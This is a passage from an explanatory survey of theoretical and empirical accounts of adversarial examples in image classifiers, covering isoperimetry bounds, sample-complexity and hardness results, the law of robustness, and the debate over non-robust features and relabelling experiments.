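- An efficient algorithm exists, and nobody has found it yet.

They regard the large literature on defences as work on the fourth hypothesis. Theorems support each of the first three hypotheses for particular artificial tasks. Other theorems concern the size of the network and the kind of solution that gradient descent favours. How much all these theorems explain depends on how closely photographs resemble the data they assume.

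### Rare errors that lie close to almost every point

Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018), in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, chose a task with a known solution. The data lie on two spheres in 500 dimensions with the same centre and radii 1 and 1.3, and the network has to tell which sphere a point is on. A robust classifier is easy to write by hand. It compares the point's distance from the centre with 1.15, so no change shorter than 0.15 can make it misclassify a point.

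Gilmer and colleagues trained a network with two hidden layers on 50 million points, and it made no errors on 20 million new ones. They then ran projected gradient descent, but moved the point back onto its sphere after every step to keep its correct class the same. The attack found errors at an average distance of 0.18 from random points on the inner sphere, while the closest two of 10,000 random points on that sphere were 1.25 apart. These errors lie exactly on the data manifold, so the dimpled manifold model cannot explain them.

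Gilmer and colleagues then proved a limit that applies to every classifier for this task. If a classifier gets a share μ of the inner sphere wrong, the average distance from a random point to the nearest error is at most about

Φ⁻¹(1 − μ) / √n,

where n is the number of dimensions and Φ⁻¹(1 − μ) is the number of standard deviations that a normally distributed quantity exceeds with probability μ. With an error rate of 1% in 500 dimensions, the limit is 2.33/22.4, or about 0.10. Reducing the error rate to one in a million raises the limit only to 0.21.

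The proof uses an isoperimetric inequality, a theorem about how compact a region of a given size can be. Of all error regions with the same area, a cap around one pole is the furthest from a typical point. But in high dimensions, almost all of a sphere's area is near the equator. A random point's height above the equator has a standard deviation of 1/√n, or 0.045 here. A cap with 1% of the area therefore begins at a height of about 0.10, which is close to most points.

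The researchers trained 60 networks of three designs, one of which had eight layers and 29 million parameters. Whenever the error rate was high enough to measure, the distance to the nearest error was close to the limit. On this task, these networks could become substantially more robust only by making fewer errors.

One of the network designs could represent the perfect solution, so the obstacle was training. The network learned that solution from unlimited data, but with a million examples it learned a boundary with the wrong shape along most of the 500 axes, even though its estimated error rate was below one in ten billion. When Gilmer and colleagues started training at a perfect solution, the network moved away from it, because the average loss could still fall while the worst-case loss rose. Other learning methods may not have this problem. *A Spectral View of Adversarially Robust Features*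 (2018) describes one that produces a nearly perfect robust classifier on the same spheres from a modest amount of data.

Real images vary more in some directions than in others, unlike points spread evenly on a sphere. To see how much this matters, Gilmer and colleagues defined an artificial error region for MNIST by cutting off the 1% of images furthest along a direction in which digits vary a great deal. The average distance to this region was 6.59, compared with 1.3 to the errors of an ordinary convolutional network with an error rate of 0.7%. Errors could therefore be about five times as far away given the geometry of MNIST, so the network's small error rate does not explain its vulnerability.

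### Data that fill the space

A classifier with no errors on normal data escapes the limit on the spheres. Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are adversarial examples inevitable?*, proved a result that covers perfect classifiers too, provided the data are spread out enough. Images are points in a cube with one dimension per pixel value, each between 0 and 1. Take any class to which the classifier assigns at most half of the cube. A random image from that class is either misclassified or within an L2 distance ε of another class's region with a probability of at least

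1 − U · exp(−2πε²) / (2πε).

U is the highest density of the class anywhere in the cube. A class spread evenly over the whole cube has a density of 1 everywhere.

Suppose a class is spread evenly over half of the cube, so U is 2. With ε = 1, the formula gives 99.94%, even though a change of length 1 is very small compared with the CIFAR-10 cube's diagonal of about 55. This again follows from an isoperimetric inequality. The rest of the cube makes up at least half of the volume, and in high dimensions, slightly enlarging any region that large makes it cover almost the whole cube.

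The guarantee depends heavily on the assumption about density. If every pixel value in a class stays within half of its range, U is 2 to the power of 3,072, and the formula gives no guarantee until ε reaches about 18, a third of the diagonal. Neighbouring pixels in photographs usually have similar values, which concentrates the images much further, so the theorem does not rule out a robust classifier for them.

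The theorem is also weak for the L∞ norm. For example, an attacker can always fool a classifier that looks at a single pixel value by changing that value by slightly more than 0.5. The L2 length of this change is tiny compared with 55, but no classifier can withstand an L∞ budget above 0.5, so failing at that budget doesn't show that a classifier is weak.

Shafahi and colleagues also tested the common belief that more pixels make a task harder to defend. They enlarged MNIST digits by replacing each pixel with a square block of identical pixels. If the blocks are b pixels wide, every L2 distance grows by a factor of b, and they proved that the change needed to fool the best possible classifier does too. Ordinary networks still became much easier to fool on the larger digits, while adversarially trained ones followed the predicted scaling.

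Digits enlarged to 56 by 56 pixels have about as many inputs as CIFAR-10 images, yet networks were far more vulnerable on CIFAR-10. The researchers attribute this to the greater variety of the photographs, which lowers U, although the two datasets differ in many other ways. They call the question in their title ill-posed because the answer depends on the true distribution of images, which nobody knows. Mahloujifar and colleagues published a related study the same year, which also covered attacks on the training data. It was based on concentration of measure, the tendency of high-dimensional data to lie close to any region that is not too small.

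Geometry of this kind can produce adversarial examples even before training. *Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks* (2025) proves that they exist in convolutional networks with random weights, for any fixed number of layers and any width. Earlier results covered fully connected networks whose layers get narrower. None of these results applies to trained weights, but they make it less surprising that ordinary training, which does not optimize for robustness, fails to produce it.

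### More examples for the same task

In Tsipras and colleagues' artificial task, accuracy and robustness inherently conflict, so more data would not help. Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, studied a task where a robust classifier exists and the only obstacle to learning it is a shortage of examples. The two classes are labelled +1 and −1. Each example is the label times a fixed but unknown vector θ, plus independent normal noise in each of the d inputs. The entries of θ have a typical size of 1, and the standard deviation of the noise grows in proportion to the fourth root of d.

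They proved that one training example is enough for 99% clean accuracy. The learner multiplies the example by its label and uses the result as the weights of a linear classifier. The same method needs on the order of ε²√d examples to make the classifier robust to L∞ perturbations of size up to ε.

Suppose there are 3,072 inputs, every entry of θ is 1 or −1, the noise has a standard deviation of 4, and the budget is 0.5. Any one input has the correct sign only 60% of the time. If the learner averages its labelled examples to get the weights, the model gives approximately these results:

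| Training examples | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy, L∞ budget 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.9% | 2% |
| 5 | above 99.9% | 88% |
| 10 | above 99.9% | 99.8% |

With one example, most of each weight is noise. As in the linear account, the errors from this noise mostly cancel on a clean image, but an attacker can make them all add up. Averaging more examples reduces the noise and therefore the error an attacker can cause.

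Schmidt and colleagues also proved that all learning algorithms need more data to be robust. With fewer than ε²√d / log d examples, up to a constant factor, every classifier they learn does about as badly as guessing under attack. In the proof, the attacker computes the best estimate of θ that the training examples allow. With few examples, this estimate is so uncertain that all its entries are smaller than the attack budget. The attacker subtracts the estimate from images of the first class and adds it to images of the second. Given only the training examples, the two classes then have the same distribution, so no classifier can tell them apart. The same change works against every learning algorithm, so these adversarial examples also transfer.

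For 3,072 inputs, √d is about 55, but the number of images needed also depends on the budget, the logarithm and the unspecified constants. In the example above, ten were enough. The theorem shows that the gap between ordinary and robust learning grows with the number of inputs. Bubeck, Price and Razenshteyn point out that a factor of √d is still modest, since learners could in principle collect that much data.

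The gap can also disappear when the data change slightly. In a second task, every input value is either +1 or −1, and random flips make each value only weakly informative. Linear classifiers still need many more examples to be robust. But a classifier that first replaces each value with its sign undoes any change smaller than 1, so one example is enough again. MNIST pixels are almost all black or white, and adding a fixed thresholding layer greatly reduced the number of training images that networks needed to be robust. The layer made no significant difference on CIFAR-10.

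Experiments on photographs fit the claim that robustness takes more data. Schmidt and colleagues adversarially trained a CIFAR-10 network until it resisted attacks on almost all its training images, but its robust accuracy on test images was only 47%. On SVHN, a collection of more than 600,000 photographs of house numbers, clean accuracy levelled off with far fewer training images than robust accuracy. These results show that robustness generalises poorly, but not that enough additional photographs would close the gap.

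### When no efficient algorithm finds the classifier

Even with enough examples, finding the robust classifier could take too long. Bubeck, Price and Razenshteyn constructed a task that a simple linear classifier can solve accurately, and for which a moderate number of examples contain enough information to identify a robust classifier. They proved that no efficient statistical query algorithm can find one. This broad class of algorithms learns from averages over the data instead of from individual examples, which is roughly how gradient descent on large batches works.

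In an example based on cryptography, each image contains its label twice, once as a faint pattern that an attacker can easily reverse and once as a bold, encrypted pattern. Someone with the key can decrypt the bold pattern and classify every image robustly. To a learner without the key, the bold pattern is indistinguishable from random noise, so the learner relies on the faint one and gets perfect clean accuracy but no robustness. A few hundred examples would be enough to recognise the right key, but a 128-bit key has 2¹²⁸ possible values to try.

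Degwekar, Nakkiran and Vaikuntanathan (2019) used standard cryptographic assumptions to construct tasks for which an efficient robust classifier exists but no efficient algorithm can learn one. They also proved a converse, that any such task can serve as a building block for cryptography.

The encrypted example also fits the non-robust-feature account, because the faint pattern is a useful feature that an attacker can reverse. It adds a reason why a network might never learn the robust alternative. However, nobody has shown that photographs contain anything like an encrypted label, and human vision suggests that their robust patterns are not hidden in this way. The theorems prove that efficient robust learning can be impossible for some tasks, but they don't prove this for image recognition.

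### The number of parameters that a smooth fit needs

Mądry and colleagues found that small networks failed under adversarial training even when they could learn the ordinary task. *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry* (2021) offers a possible reason. Bubeck and Sellke measure smoothness by the Lipschitz constant, the largest ratio of a change in the output to the length of the input change that caused it. If the constant is L, an attacker has to move an input by at least 1/L to change the output by 1.

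Suppose a model with p parameters trains on n examples with d inputs each, and the labels contain some randomness. The law states that if the model fits the training labels more closely than the noise level, its Lipschitz constant is at least of the order of

√(nd/p).

The noise level is the average squared error of the best possible predictions, so a model can get below it on the training data only by memorising some of the noise. Fitting n examples this closely ordinarily takes about n parameters, but a smooth fit, with a Lipschitz constant of about 1, takes about n times d, where d is the input dimension.

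The law assumes isoperimetry, which here means that a smooth function of a random input almost always has a value close to its average. Normal distributions and uniform distributions on spheres and cubes have this property. In outline, the proof goes as follows:

1. Choose one function with Lipschitz constant L before seeing the data. By isoperimetry, its output is far from its average with a probability of only about exp(−d/L²).
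2. To fit random labels of +1 and −1, the output has to be far from its average on a large share of the n examples. The probability of this is about exp(−nd/L²).
3. A model with p parameters of limited size can represent roughly exp(p) meaningfully different functions, ignoring logarithms.
4. The probability that any of them fits the data is therefore at most about exp(p − nd/L²). This is tiny unless L² is at least about nd/p.

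CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images of 3,072 values each, so nd is about 154 million. Without constants and logarithms, the law gives these minimum values for the Lipschitz constant, with a second column for data that vary in only 20 ways:

| Parameters | Minimum with d = 3,072 | Minimum with d = 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 50,000 | 55 | 4.5 |
| 1.5 million | 10 | 0.8 |
| 10 million | 3.9 | 0.3 |
| 154 million | 1 | 0.08 |

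The rate is close to the best possible. Bubeck and Sellke describe a function that stores every training image with its label and places a smooth bump around each one. For CIFAR-10, this function needs 50,000 × 3,073 numbers, again about 154 million. On the idealised data of the theorem, it outputs zero for almost every new input, so it is useless as a classifier. A model can therefore have enough parameters for a smooth fit and still generalise badly.

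### The correction for effective dimension

Photographs vary in far fewer ways than they have pixels. Bubeck and Sellke hope that the law still holds if d stands for this smaller effective dimension, and they can prove this for certain curved surfaces. They also compared the law with Mądry and colleagues' experiments on MNIST, but called the comparison highly speculative. MNIST has 60,000 images of 784 pixels each, so the original law would require 47 million parameters. In the experiments, robust accuracy jumped from about 10% to about 90% at around 200,000 parameters and reached about 95% at around 3 million. An effective dimension between 15 and 150 would lower the requirement to between 1 and 10 million parameters, much closer to the experimental results.

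Salvatore and colleagues estimate that the natural CIFAR-10 images of one class occupy about 10 to 20 dimensions, which would reduce the requirement from 154 million parameters to at most 1 million. Many vulnerable networks are larger than that, so a shortage of parameters could not explain their vulnerability. But the low dimension may understate the requirement, because Bubeck and Sellke note that d-dimensional data confined to a sphere of radius r behave as if their dimension were d/r². With a radius of 0.1, 20 dimensions count as 2,000, and the requirement rises to 100 million.

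Bubeck and Sellke's prediction for ImageNet is just as sensitive to the effective dimension. They assumed one about a hundred times smaller than the roughly 200,000 values in an image, and concluded that a robust model would need 10 to 100 billion parameters. Robust ImageNet networks at the time had between 100 million and 1 billion, so they suggested that the networks might be too small. They also cite a published estimate of about 40 for ImageNet's dimension. With 14 million images, that gives 560 million parameters, which is within the range of those networks.

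The law also does not apply if training stops once the training error reaches the noise level. In addition, it concerns only the function's steepest point in the input space. Bubeck and Sellke point out that a function can fit the data and still be almost flat on average, so a large Lipschitz constant does not imply that typical images have adversarial examples nearby.

### Later versions of the law

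The factor d comes entirely from isoperimetry. Wu, Huang and Zhang (2022), in *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry*, dropped that assumption and proved a minimum of order √(n/p) for any data in a bounded region. For CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 training images, this falls below 1 once a network has more than 50,000 parameters. They also proved a minimum of order n^(1/d) for models of any size. With CIFAR-10's 3,072 inputs, n^(1/d) equals 1.004, so this second bound rules out almost nothing.

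Bubeck and Sellke assumed that the weights are not too large, and they showed that the law can fail without this assumption in three-layer networks. Shmalo (2026), in *A law of robustness for two-layer neural networks with arbitrary weights*, proved the law without this assumption for two-layer networks with piecewise-linear activations such as ReLU, though with a bound weaker by one logarithmic factor. Peter (2026), in *Four Extensions of the Universal Law of Robustness*, extended the law to data with more frequent extreme values, models with several outputs, and examples that depend on one another.

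Peter also worked out explicit constants, without trying to optimize them. For a model with 50,000 parameters on CIFAR-10, the minimum Lipschitz constant guaranteed by his basic version is below 0.06, even if the images satisfied isoperimetry as well as a normal distribution does. Any function that gives clearly different outputs to typical images of different classes is steeper than that. The proofs establish how smoothness scales with the number of parameters, but they don't give a usable minimum Lipschitz constant for a real network.

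*The Price of Robustness* (von Berg et al., 2026) replaces the Lipschitz constant with the average distance to the decision boundary, which is closer to what an attacker exploits. As Peter summarises the result, a classifier that fits all n examples has an average distance of at most the order of p/(n√d), where p, the logarithm of the number of available classifiers, must be at least n. Keeping the distance constant therefore requires p to be about n√d, or 2.8 million for CIFAR-10, far less than 154 million.

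Having enough parameters does not guarantee robustness. Peter cites work by Bombari and colleagues (2023) in which one simple type of model stayed non-robust at every size, while another became robust once it had about nd parameters. Bubeck and Sellke had left open how smoothness on the training data relates to robust accuracy on new data. *Does Order Matter* (More, Das and colleagues, 2026) proved part of the connection. If a sufficiently smooth function fits noisy labels below the noise level, its loss under attack is also low on the training data, but on new data that loss cannot fall below the noise level. The function therefore appears more robust on its training examples than it is.

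### What gradient descent prefers

Even with enough data and parameters, a network can end up non-robust because gradient descent may converge to a non-robust solution among those that fit the data. For example, two different networks can fit 100 training examples, 50 from each class, that all have length √3,072 (about 55) and are at right angles to each other. One network has a single neuron per class, whose weights are the sum of that class's examples. The other has a neuron for each example, which responds only if the input's overlap with that example is more than half the maximum.

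The two networks classify the training examples equally well, but an attacker can fool the first with a change of length 5.5. The attacker subtracts a hundredth of every example in the image's own class and adds a hundredth of every example in the other class. This lowers the output of the correct class's neuron by 50 small amounts and raises the other neuron's output by 50 small amounts. In the second network, the change overlaps too little with each example to activate a neuron for the wrong class, and no change shorter than about 28 can fool it.

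Gradient descent tends towards solutions that separate the classes with small weights, and the first network needs much smaller ones. In this example, the sum of squared weights is at least seven times as large with separate neurons as with shared ones. *Gradient Methods Provably Converge to Non-Robust Networks* (Vardi et al., 2022) proves that this tendency leads to non-robust networks in a more general setting. The proof covers two-layer ReLU networks whose training examples are nearly at right angles to each other. Small L2 changes to the input can fool the networks that gradient descent converges to, although robust networks that fit the same data exist.

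The proof adds up all the training examples, each multiplied by its label. Moving an input in the direction of this sum raises every neuron that supports the first class and lowers every neuron that supports the second, so an attacker can move along it to reach the first class or against it to reach the second. The argument requires the number of examples times the largest inner product between any two to be smaller than an example's squared length. CIFAR-10 is far from meeting this condition, because its 50,000 images cannot all be close enough to perpendicular in 3,072 dimensions.

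Frei and colleagues reached a similar conclusion about accuracy on new data. *Feature Averaging* (2024) describes their result as showing that gradient descent finds networks with perfect clean accuracy that small input changes can fool, even though networks with perfect robust accuracy exist. *Feature Averaging* proves that each neuron learns a weighted average of the useful features instead of learning them separately. This is the same weakness as in the first network above, with features in place of individual training examples, so it can persist even when there are many examples of each feature.

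The result depends on the design of the network as well as on gradient descent. Min and Vidal (2024) studied similar data but replaced the ReLU with a polynomial version, and proved that gradient descent then finds a network that is both accurate and robust. This is evidence against the idea that gradient descent always leads to fragile solutions, although the proof also covers only shallow networks and artificial data.

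Zeyuan Allen-Zhu and Yuanzhi Li proposed that adversarial training changes a network through what they call feature purification. They model an image as a combination of a few active features from a large set. Ordinary training gives each neuron one main feature plus small amounts of many others. Suppose a neuron has a weight of 1 on its main feature and 0.02 on each of 1,000 others. If ten of the others are active at strength 1, they shift its response by only 0.2. An attacker who spreads a change of length 1 evenly over all 1,000 can shift it by 0.63. Adversarial training removes most of these small weights and leaves the main feature in place.

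Unlike superposition, this mixing occurs even if the network has enough dimensions to keep all its features apart. It also differs from Ilyas and colleagues' explanation, in which adversarial training makes a network rely less on fragile but informative patterns. If adversarial training only removed this mixing, a network could become robust without losing information about the label. But clean accuracy usually drops, which suggests that adversarial training also discards some useful patterns or that it needs more data and parameters than these networks had.

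## What training on mislabelled adversarial images shows

Ilyas and colleagues trained new networks only on adversarial examples labelled with the attacker's target class, and these networks still classified normal photographs far better than chance. One explanation is that they learned patterns that belong to the photographs, which would be useful even to a network without flaws. A rival explanation is that they only learned quirks of the network used to make the adversarial examples, which would make the result weaker evidence about the data.

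### Robust features that leak into the labels

The new networks might have learned from robust features, because an attack also pushes those features slightly towards the target class. The earlier task with two inputs illustrates how much such a push can matter. Ordinary training gives the robust input, whose mean is ±1, a weight of 1 and the fragile input a weight of 20. An attack of length 0.4 therefore moves the fragile input by almost 0.4 and the robust one by only 0.02.

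Suppose a new classifier trains on the attacked examples but uses only the robust input. If the attacker chose the target classes at random, the only connection between this input and the new labels is the shift of 0.02. With 50,000 examples, that shift is about three times the sampling error, so the classifier will almost certainly learn the right sign and reach 84% accuracy on normal examples. If the attacker always chose the opposite class, the robust input points away from the new label, with a mean of −0.98, and the classifier learns the wrong sign and scores 16%. A classifier that uses both inputs from this second set still scores 91%, because the attack reversed the fragile input.

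Goh ran a test of this kind on CIFAR-10. He took ten features, each a weighted sum of pixels, from a linear classifier trained to be robust. Because the features are linear, he could prove that they withstand L2 changes of up to 0.25. He then trained another linear classifier on the relabelled images, using only these features. On normal test images, it scored 23.5% after training on the random set and 6.81% after training on the deterministic set. Guessing would score 10%.

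Robust features therefore explain part of the result for random targets. Goh compares the 23.5% with a total of 88%, which appears to be the figure for Restricted ImageNet. On CIFAR-10 the new networks scored 63.3%, so the leak may matter more than his comparison suggests. The 23.5% is also a lower bound on the leak, since a deep network could learn robust features that are not linear. On the deterministic set, the robust features made the classifier worse than guessing, and Goh concluded that non-robust features plausibly account for most of the accuracy there. Engstrom and colleagues replied that they had designed the deterministic set with this problem in mind.

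*Investigating Human-Identifiable Features Hidden in Adversarial Perturbations* (2023) suggests another explanation, that the changes contain features people can recognise and the new network learns from those. This would make the patterns less strange but not robust, because a shape that people recognise when they see the change by itself can still be faint enough for an attacker to erase.

### Copying the first network

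Wallace (2019), in *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*, obtained a similar result without altering any pixels. He trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 for only two passes through the data, reaching a test accuracy of 63.1%. He then used it to label all 50,000 training images and kept only the 18,768 it got wrong, along with its incorrect labels. A new ResNet-18 trained only on these mislabelled images reached 49.7% accuracy on the normal test set.

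Wallace then used a network that recognised handwritten digits with 99.1% accuracy to label pictures of clothing, so that a dress might be labelled "8". A new network trained on the clothing pictures with these labels classified 91.04% of real digits correctly. He concluded that the relabelling experiment is a case of distillation, in which one model learns to reproduce another's outputs. The wrong labels come from a trained network, so they contain information about it.

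Engstrom and colleagues accepted most of this description. The new network cannot have copied the first one's weights, because the experiment also works when the two have different designs. It must have copied the features, as Engstrom and colleagues had hypothesized. Those features help it classify new photographs only if they predict the correct labels. For example, a mediocre network may call a horse on grass a "frog" because it associates green with frogs. A second network trained on that label learns the same association, which lets it do better than chance because frogs often appear against green.

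One of Wallace's examples seems to contradict this reply, but its result depends on memorisation. He scattered 32 points at random in a square, gave them random labels, and trained a small network to memorise them. A second network, trained only on adversarial examples for the first, classified 23 of the 32 original points correctly. Random labels contain no pattern to learn, so neither network could do better than a coin toss on new points with random labels. Ilyas and colleagues tested on photographs that neither of their networks had seen, so memorisation cannot explain their result.

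A more serious possibility is that enough labels from the first network determine everything it does. For a linear classifier with d inputs, d + 1 labelled points can be enough. If the same were true of deep networks, the new network would recover the first one's robust features as well as the fragile ones, even from the deterministic set. Its accuracy would not then show that the fragile features are sufficient.

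Engstrom and colleagues gave two reasons to doubt this. First, Milli and colleagues had failed to reconstruct a ResNet-18 from its outputs on images of random noise. Second, Nakkiran's non-transferring examples also carry the labels that the first network assigns them, yet a network trained on them did not reproduce the first network's behaviour. The second reason is stronger, because random noise is a poor substitute for photographs, while Nakkiran's images differ from those in the original experiment only in how he made the changes.

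Wallace's results limit what the relabelling experiment can prove. Pictures of clothing contain no digits, yet their labels passed on functions that the digit network computes and that work on digits. Likewise, a photograph altered so that a network classifies it as "ship" need not contain a feature of ships that exists independently of any network. The experiment still shows that ordinary networks compute functions that predict the class of new photographs and that an attacker can reverse. Such functions meet the definition of useful, non-robust features.

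### A proof that the copying works

In *Theoretical Understanding of Learning from Adversarial Perturbations*, Kumano, Kera and Yamasaki (2024) proved that simple networks can learn in this way. They studied a network with one hidden layer, trained on examples that are all at right angles to each other. They showed that even changes to a few pixels contain enough information about the classes for a new network to generalise. Under mild conditions, this network's decision boundary matches that of an ordinarily trained one except in specific regions.

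In a second paper, *Wide Two-Layer Networks can Learn from Adversarial Perturbations*, Kumano and colleagues removed the condition on the data. They proved that a wide two-layer network trained on mislabelled adversarial examples makes the same predictions as one trained on clean, correctly labelled examples. They assumed two classes, a final layer with fixed weights, and idealised gradient descent with infinitely small steps.

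A linear classifier gives some intuition for these results. Suppose its weights are the sum of all its training images, each multiplied by a label of +1 or −1. An attacker picks a random target class for each image and moves the image a distance of 0.5 in the direction that the weights associate with that class. A second classifier's weights are then the sum of the altered images, each multiplied by its target label.

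The photographs mostly cancel because their content is unrelated to the random labels. With 50,000 images of length 14, their sum has a length of about 14 × √50,000, or 3,100. The small changes all point in the same direction, so their sum has a length of 0.5 × 50,000 = 25,000. The second classifier's weights therefore point within about 7 degrees of the first's.

The calculation works whatever the first classifier has learned. If it had memorised noise, the second classifier would learn the same noise and do badly on new photographs. The second classifier would also learn any robust features the first had learned, which is the leak that Goh measured. In this simple case, both Wallace and the original researchers are right, because the changes to the images pass on what the first classifier learned, and accuracy on new photographs depends on whether that was useful.

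### One kind of brittleness among many

In the 2019 discussion that Engstrom and colleagues published, Justin Gilmer and Dan Hendrycks argued that the finding is one case of a general weakness, in which networks rely on superficial correlations and fail when the data change. In their view, an adversarial example is the worst possible change in the data.

They pointed to networks trained and tested on photographs filtered to keep only the finest detail. The filtered pictures look plain grey to people, but the networks still assigned 50% of ImageNet images to the correct one of 1,000 classes.

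This result supports the existence of non-robust features, and the copying objection does not apply to it because the labels are correct and no attack or first network is involved. Patterns that people cannot see do predict the class of a photograph. However, the filtered pictures do not show that small adversarial changes work by altering these patterns.

Gilmer and Hendrycks also warned against treating small pixel changes as the whole problem. In one test, adversarial training lowered accuracy on foggy images from 85.7% to 55.3%. They inferred that adversarially trained networks rely on a different set of superficial patterns. In the medical image experiments by Mouton and colleagues, however, adversarially trained networks mostly did better on degraded images, so the effect depends on the kind of image and the kind of degradation.

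Engstrom and colleagues agreed that small changes bounded by a norm are only a tiny part of what networks should withstand. But they did not think the field had always seen brittleness as a consequence of relying on useful features. Most researchers had treated sensitivity to noise as a flaw that would disappear in better models.

### Training without labels

If fragile patterns carry real information about photographs, they might be expected to help any method that learns well from photographs. Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, tested this with ordinary training and three methods that learn without labels:

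- Contrastive learning trains a network to give similar outputs for two altered copies of the same image.
- Masked image modelling trains it to fill in hidden patches.
- Diffusion models learn to remove noise from an image.

They built two training sets by matching features as Ilyas and colleagues had done, one with a robust network and one with an ordinary network. For the second set, they changed each starting photograph by an L2 distance of at most 0.5. They trained a network without labels, then fitted a linear classifier to its features and measured the classifier's accuracy on normal test images. They divided this accuracy by the accuracy the same method reached with the original photographs. The score was the lowest ratio across the four methods.

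On CIFAR-10, the robust features scored 0.791 and the non-robust features 0.307. On Tiny-ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet, the scores were 0.672 and 0.134. With ordinary training alone, both kinds had worked well. Li and colleagues concluded that non-robust features are shortcuts tied to one way of training, and compared these features to a backdoor, a meaningless mark planted in training images so that a network associates it with a class.

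This result could also occur because the changes are faint. Each image in the non-robust set is a normal photograph of something other than its label, with a small change added. In ordinary training, the labels reward the network for detecting that change. Training without labels does little to make a network encode it, because the photograph dominates what the network has to match or reconstruct. The linear classifier then gets little information about the change, however informative the change may be.

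Li and colleagues also made sets of images that began as random noise, so that no photograph could dominate. One set used features from a contrastive network. Contrastive learning on this set gave 60.0% accuracy, ordinary training 18.7%, diffusion 13.7% and masked modelling 10.1%, so the training method clearly matters here. The difference was much smaller for features from a masked-modelling network, where masked modelling gave 22.2% and contrastive learning 21.7%.

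Attacks also transferred poorly between training methods. Attacks on a network with ordinary training transferred well to networks of other designs trained the same way, but badly to a network of the original design trained contrastively. In another test, attacks aimed at the contrastive objective lowered a classifier's accuracy only from 78.5% to 70.3%, while attacks aimed directly at classification lowered it to 0.8%. However, a simplified version of the contrastive attack lowered it to 33.2%, and Li and colleagues acknowledge that the distinction between training methods is not absolute.

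The disagreement is partly about what "useful" means. Ilyas and colleagues call a feature useful if it predicts the label, while Li and colleagues also require it to help under other training objectives. Li and colleagues' evidence does count against the stronger idea that the data alone determine which fragile patterns networks share. Ilyas and colleagues had not claimed this in 2019, since they allowed that some models might never learn some features, but their explanation of transfer needs to include the training objective as well as the data.

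Li and colleagues questioned the robust features as well. Under AutoAttack, a standard suite of strong attacks, an ordinary network trained on a robustified set was 12.4% accurate at an L∞ budget of 4/255. Some of the robustness came from routine processing of the training images. Randomly flipping, cropping and recolouring them raised robust accuracy from 8.2% to 20.8% at an L2 budget of 0.5. The researchers concluded that robust features in the data are not enough to make a network robust.

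### Sorting adversarial examples

An attack may exploit useful features in some images and quirks of a particular network in others. *Natural Jammers* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) summarises a 2021 study by Kim, Lee and Ro that separated non-robust features using an information bottleneck, which limits how much information a network can pass on. According to this summary, only some of the non-robust features drove the wrong predictions.

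Crawford and colleagues sorted individual adversarial examples with a measure based on transfer:

1. Train four more networks with the same design and method as the network under attack, but with different random starting weights.
2. Average the four networks' outputs for the original image, and do the same for its adversarial version.
3. Measure the difference between the two averages.
4. Divide it by the typical difference between normal images from the same two classes.

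A score near 1 means that the other networks respond to the change as they would to a real change of class. A score near 0 means that only the attacked network responds to it. Crawford and colleagues call such an example an adversarial bug.

To check the measure, they repeated the relabelling experiment on CIFAR-10. Training on ordinary adversarial examples gave test accuracies of 62.0% for random targets and 33.4% for deterministic ones. When they used Nakkiran's method to make examples that don't transfer, the accuracies fell to 11.3% and 7.8%.

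They also cropped, rotated, flipped and recoloured the adversarial images slightly, as in training. The ordinary examples kept their target label in 95.1% of cases, but the non-transferring ones kept it in only 3.9%. For 85.7% of the non-transferring examples, the attacked network went back to the correct answer. Adversarial bugs therefore seem to occupy regions so small that a slight change to an image can move it outside them.

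The table gives the share of successful attacks on CIFAR-10 networks that scored below 0.10. The middle column is for sharpness-aware minimisation, a training method that keeps the loss low when the weights change slightly.

| L∞ budget | Ordinary training | Sharpness-aware training | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 64.3% | 27.8% | – |
| 3/255 | 39.6% | 16.2% | – |
| 5/255 | 14.5% | 3.8% | 42.8% |
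| 8/255 | 0.2% | 0.2% | 36.6% |
| 16/255 | – | – | 24.5% |
| 32/255 | – | – | 3.5% |

At the usual budget of 8/255, almost every successful attack on an ordinary network also affects its retrained copies, but at 1/255 most do not. The bugs still exist at 8/255, because an image that a bug can flip at 1/255 can be flipped in the same way at the larger budget. They account for a low share of attacks there because the larger budget leads attacks to use changes that the retrained copies also respond to.

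The sharpness-aware networks are the best evidence that there are two separate weaknesses. Sharpness-aware training removed many bugs, but the fragile features that these networks share with their copies were as easy to change as those in ordinary networks. The smallest L∞ change that altered these features averaged 0.013 for both kinds of network, on a scale from 0 to 1. Adversarial training gave some protection against both weaknesses, and raised that average to 0.051.

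Crawford and colleagues also used the measure to answer Li's doubts about robust features. Those features might be insufficient if networks trained on robustified images failed because of bugs. But at 8/255, only 9.6% of the successful attacks on such a network scored below 0.10. The network had apparently gone back to using fragile patterns, because when the researchers generated another training set from its features, the images resembled those made with an ordinary network.

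The measure depends on the assumption that whatever retrained copies share comes from the data. But the copies also share a design and a training method, so a flaw that these produce every time would count as a feature of the data. This is a real concern because attacks transferred poorly between training methods in Li's results. Repeating the measurement with copies that differ in design and training objective would show how many of the supposed data features remain.

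### Patterns that mislead without an attacker

A feature that predicts the class on average can still point to the wrong class for a particular image. In the task with two inputs, the fragile input does this in 2.3% of normal examples. Zhang and colleagues looked for such cases among ImageNet's 50,000 validation images by comparing an ordinary ResNet-50 with a robust one.

The ordinary network misclassified 2,140 unmodified images (4.3%) that the robust network classified correctly. Zhang and colleagues call these images "jammed". The reverse happened on 5,002 images. Across 17 robust networks of several designs, between 3.1% and 5.3% of images were jammed.

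Zhang and colleagues then filtered out fine detail from the images. The ordinary network now classified 31.8% of the jammed images correctly, but its accuracy on images that both networks had got right fell from 100% to 85.1%. They infer that fine patterns had been overriding correct evidence in the jammed images.

The inference needs a baseline because the researchers selected the jammed images for being ones the ordinary network got wrong. Its accuracy on them therefore started at zero, and no change could lower it. Cropping 2% from the edge, which does not target fine detail, also removed 738 of the 2,140 images from the jammed set and brought in 873 others. The ordinary network's average confidence on jammed images was only 52%, so many of them may lie close to a decision boundary, where almost any small change can alter the answer. Running the same tests on images where two ordinary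 networks disagree would help separate these explanations.

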